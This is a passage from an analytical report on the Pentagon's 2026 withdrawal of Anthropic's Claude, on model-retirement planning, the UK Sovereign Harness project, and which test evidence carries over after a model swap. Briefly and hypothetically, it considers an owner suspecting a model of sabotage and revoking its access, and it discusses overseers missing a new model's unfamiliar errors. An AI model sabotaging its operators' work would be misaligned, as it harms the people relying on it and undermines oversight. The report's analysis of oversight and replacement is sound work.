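Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, and Prensa Libre carried the report in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was 214 days after the order and 34 days after the deadline. It is less clear whether every contractor has finished, or what happened at the National Security Agency, a part of the Pentagon that was starting to use Mythos, according to news reports in April.

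*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to the large number of systems that contained Claude. Nobody has published how long each part of the work took, but several obstacles are easy to identify.

Approval was one issue in replacing Claude. Testers compared each new Claude model's answers with those of earlier models and of people. A replacement from another company presumably needs at least as much checking. Its supplier may also need clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months.

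Claude also sorted and analysed intelligence in Maven. Maven was probably the most important system to change, yet that change was finished months before the rest. This suggests the smaller, scattered uses took longest, perhaps because staff had to find them first. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory was still telling its contractors to search for Anthropic products and remove them by 1 September, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). Trade associations told the California court that their members had "no clear guidance" about products that contained work done with Anthropic's help. A contractor might know that its software doesn't run Claude but not know which parts of the code Claude wrote.

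Prompts and workflows cause trouble even after the new model is running. Suppose the pump agent is instructed to put the part number on the last line, which the ordering software reads. The old model always did this. The new one adds "Let me know if you need anything else" at the end, and the software tries to place an order with that sentence as the part number. A programmer can fix this in minutes, but an office with 200 such prompts has to check them all.

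Users also have to learn how the new model behaves. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He gave no measurements, and he had an incentive to describe the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed missing connections, such as access to an inbox, so this is weak evidence about the models themselves.

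Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. That reason doesn't depend on who was right in the dispute. If a second model had already been approved on the classified networks, the Pentagon could have started moving work to it in March.

### The steps of an orderly retirement

A platform owner could avoid many of these delays by planning a model's retirement before it becomes necessary. The steps below use the pump agent as an example.

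1. List what depends on the model. The list includes agents, prompts, contractors' products and any software that reads the model's output, such as the workshop schedule that uses the agent's delivery times.
2. Test the replacement on the same tasks. Testers include shipments that the old model got wrong or refused to handle. If the old model declined to order from a depot under investigation and the new one doesn't, the office has lost a safeguard it may not have known about.
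3. Run both. The new model proposes orders alongside the old one for a few weeks. Only one of them has the power to order, or 24 pumps may arrive.
4. Tell users. Sergeants need to know the date of the change, where to report problems and how the new model's mistakes differ from the old one's.
5. Revoke access. Removing the model leaves the agent's login, keys and permissions in place for another program to misuse. The owner cancels them and stops any other agents that the old one created.
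6. Keep the logs. If a wrong order comes to light in November, investigators need to know which model placed it and what that model had read.
7. Settle what happens to memory and data. The note "the northern depot is slow" may be a fact or an old mistake. The owner can pass on notes with a traceable source, delete the rest and have the supplier return or destroy any data it holds.

Running both models gives better evidence than testing the new one alone. At a depot with 200 late shipments a day, two weeks produce 2,800 comparisons. If the models choose different orders 5% of the time, a person has 140 cases to check, which takes about 23 hours at ten minutes each. Suppose both orders are acceptable in 112 of these cases, only the old model is right in 20, and only the new one is right in eight. The new model chooses 12 more wrong orders than the old one in two weeks, or almost one more a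 day. The owner can look for a pattern in the 20 cases before deciding whether to switch. Comparing the models doesn't reveal mistakes they both made, so someone should also check a sample of the cases where they agreed.

If the owner suspects sabotage, it has to revoke the model's access before a replacement is ready, and the sergeants go back to phoning depots in the meantime. The Pentagon used the language of an emergency but followed something closer to the slower schedule, which was probably safer in the middle of a war.

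The Pentagon's order to remove Claude from every system started with a deadline, and the search for Anthropic products was still going on four months later. The order could also conflict with the need to keep records. If investigators want to know whether Claude contributed to a mistaken strike in Iran, they may need to run the same version again on the same reports, because logs may not be enough. The Pentagon hasn't said whether it kept a sealed copy of the model for this purpose.

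### A planned withdrawal: GAMECHANGER

The Pentagon also withdrew GAMECHANGER, an AI search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, without any dispute. CDAO closed it on 26 June 2026 and moved its data to GenAI.mil, starting with Google's Gemini Enterprise. Users got a trial version of the new search the same day. They were also given an address for questions and promised the full version later in the summer.

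This was a much easier job. The same office ran the old tool and the new platform, the documents were its own, and a failed search rarely endangers anyone. The plan had several of the right elements, including a fixed date, a named destination for the data and a contact.

The old search closed on the day the trial version of the new one opened, so users couldn't compare the two on live questions. The public announcement carries the same date, although users may have had earlier notice. A short overlap would have been useful because the new tool may fail differently. When a search engine misses a regulation, an experienced user may notice that it isn't in the list of results, but a language model may give a fluent answer based on the wrong regulation. CDAO could have run a few hundred recent searches through both tools and checked whether the new one found the same documents.

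### Building for replacement: Sovereign Harness

On 2 December 2026 the British government announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite, a defence software company, for a project called Sovereign Harness. The project is meant to let the armed forces swap AI models from many suppliers "without replacing the systems underneath", according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). It extends Cobalt, Arondite's orchestration platform, which the Royal Navy, 16 Air Assault Brigade and the UK Commando Force already use.

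Each application sends its requests to the harness in the same format, and the harness translates them for whichever model is in use. If 30 applications connect directly to one supplier's model, engineers have to rewrite 30 connections to change supplier, but with a harness they write only one. The harness could also keep the kind of list the Pentagon seems to have had to compile while removing Claude, showing everything that uses the model.

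The armed forces would come to depend on whoever supplies the shared part, as with NGC2's data layer. Companies in the British scheme keep the intellectual property they create, so Arondite could become the next supplier that is difficult to replace unless the ministry owns the format that applications use to send requests. The contract also pays for development, and the government hasn't yet demonstrated a swap.

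Changing a model requires testing as well as engineering. If a change takes 100 days, with 60 spent on connections and 40 on testing, a perfect harness would still leave the 40 days of testing. In its announcement, the government promises easier swaps but doesn't mention re-testing after them.

### What test evidence survives a swap

A new model inherits some of the old system's evidence, depending on which part of the system the evidence concerns.

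| Evidence from the old system | Value after a new model arrives |
|---|---|
| Ordinary code blocks any order over $4,000 | Still good, after a check that the new model's orders go through the same code |
| The ordering system rejects a repeated request | Still good, if the new agent reuses the original request's key |
| The agent handled 300 shipments without a failure | Says little about the new model, but testers can reuse the shipments |
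| Other software can read the agent's output | Has to be tested again |
| Sergeants caught 60% of planted errors | Doubtful, because the new model's errors may look different |
| The weekly check for changed behaviour rarely raises a false alarm | Needs a new frozen copy and a new baseline |

If programmers rewrote the prompts until the new model passed all 300 shipments, a perfect score on the same shipments would partly reflect the rewriting. They could instead adjust the prompts on 100 shipments and save the other 200 for the test, although 200 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is likely below about 1.5%.

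The evidence about sergeants is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the old model's typical mistake was a wrong part number, and the sergeants learned to check that first. If the new model gets part numbers right but sometimes misreads delivery dates, it may make fewer mistakes overall while more of them get past the sergeants. For example, if the sergeants caught six of the old model's ten errors a month but catch only two of the new model's eight, six errors get through each month instead of four.

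Fixed rules work the same way with any model, so a platform that relies on them can change suppliers with less re-testing than one that relies on the model's good behaviour. Limits on use also remain in place after a change of supplier if the platform enforces them. Anthropic's two prohibitions stopped applying to the Pentagon's systems when Claude was removed, and any unit that had counted on them as a safeguard now needs another, such as a platform rule.

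Making models easy to swap could increase the testing burden, because every approved model needs its own evidence. Testing four models on ten tasks, with 300 runs per model on each task, takes 12,000 runs. At ten minutes a run, checking them would take 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Testing only the main model and one standby for each task would halve the total to 6,000 runs, and the platform would still have a replacement if its main supplier fell behind, failed a test or refused a contract.
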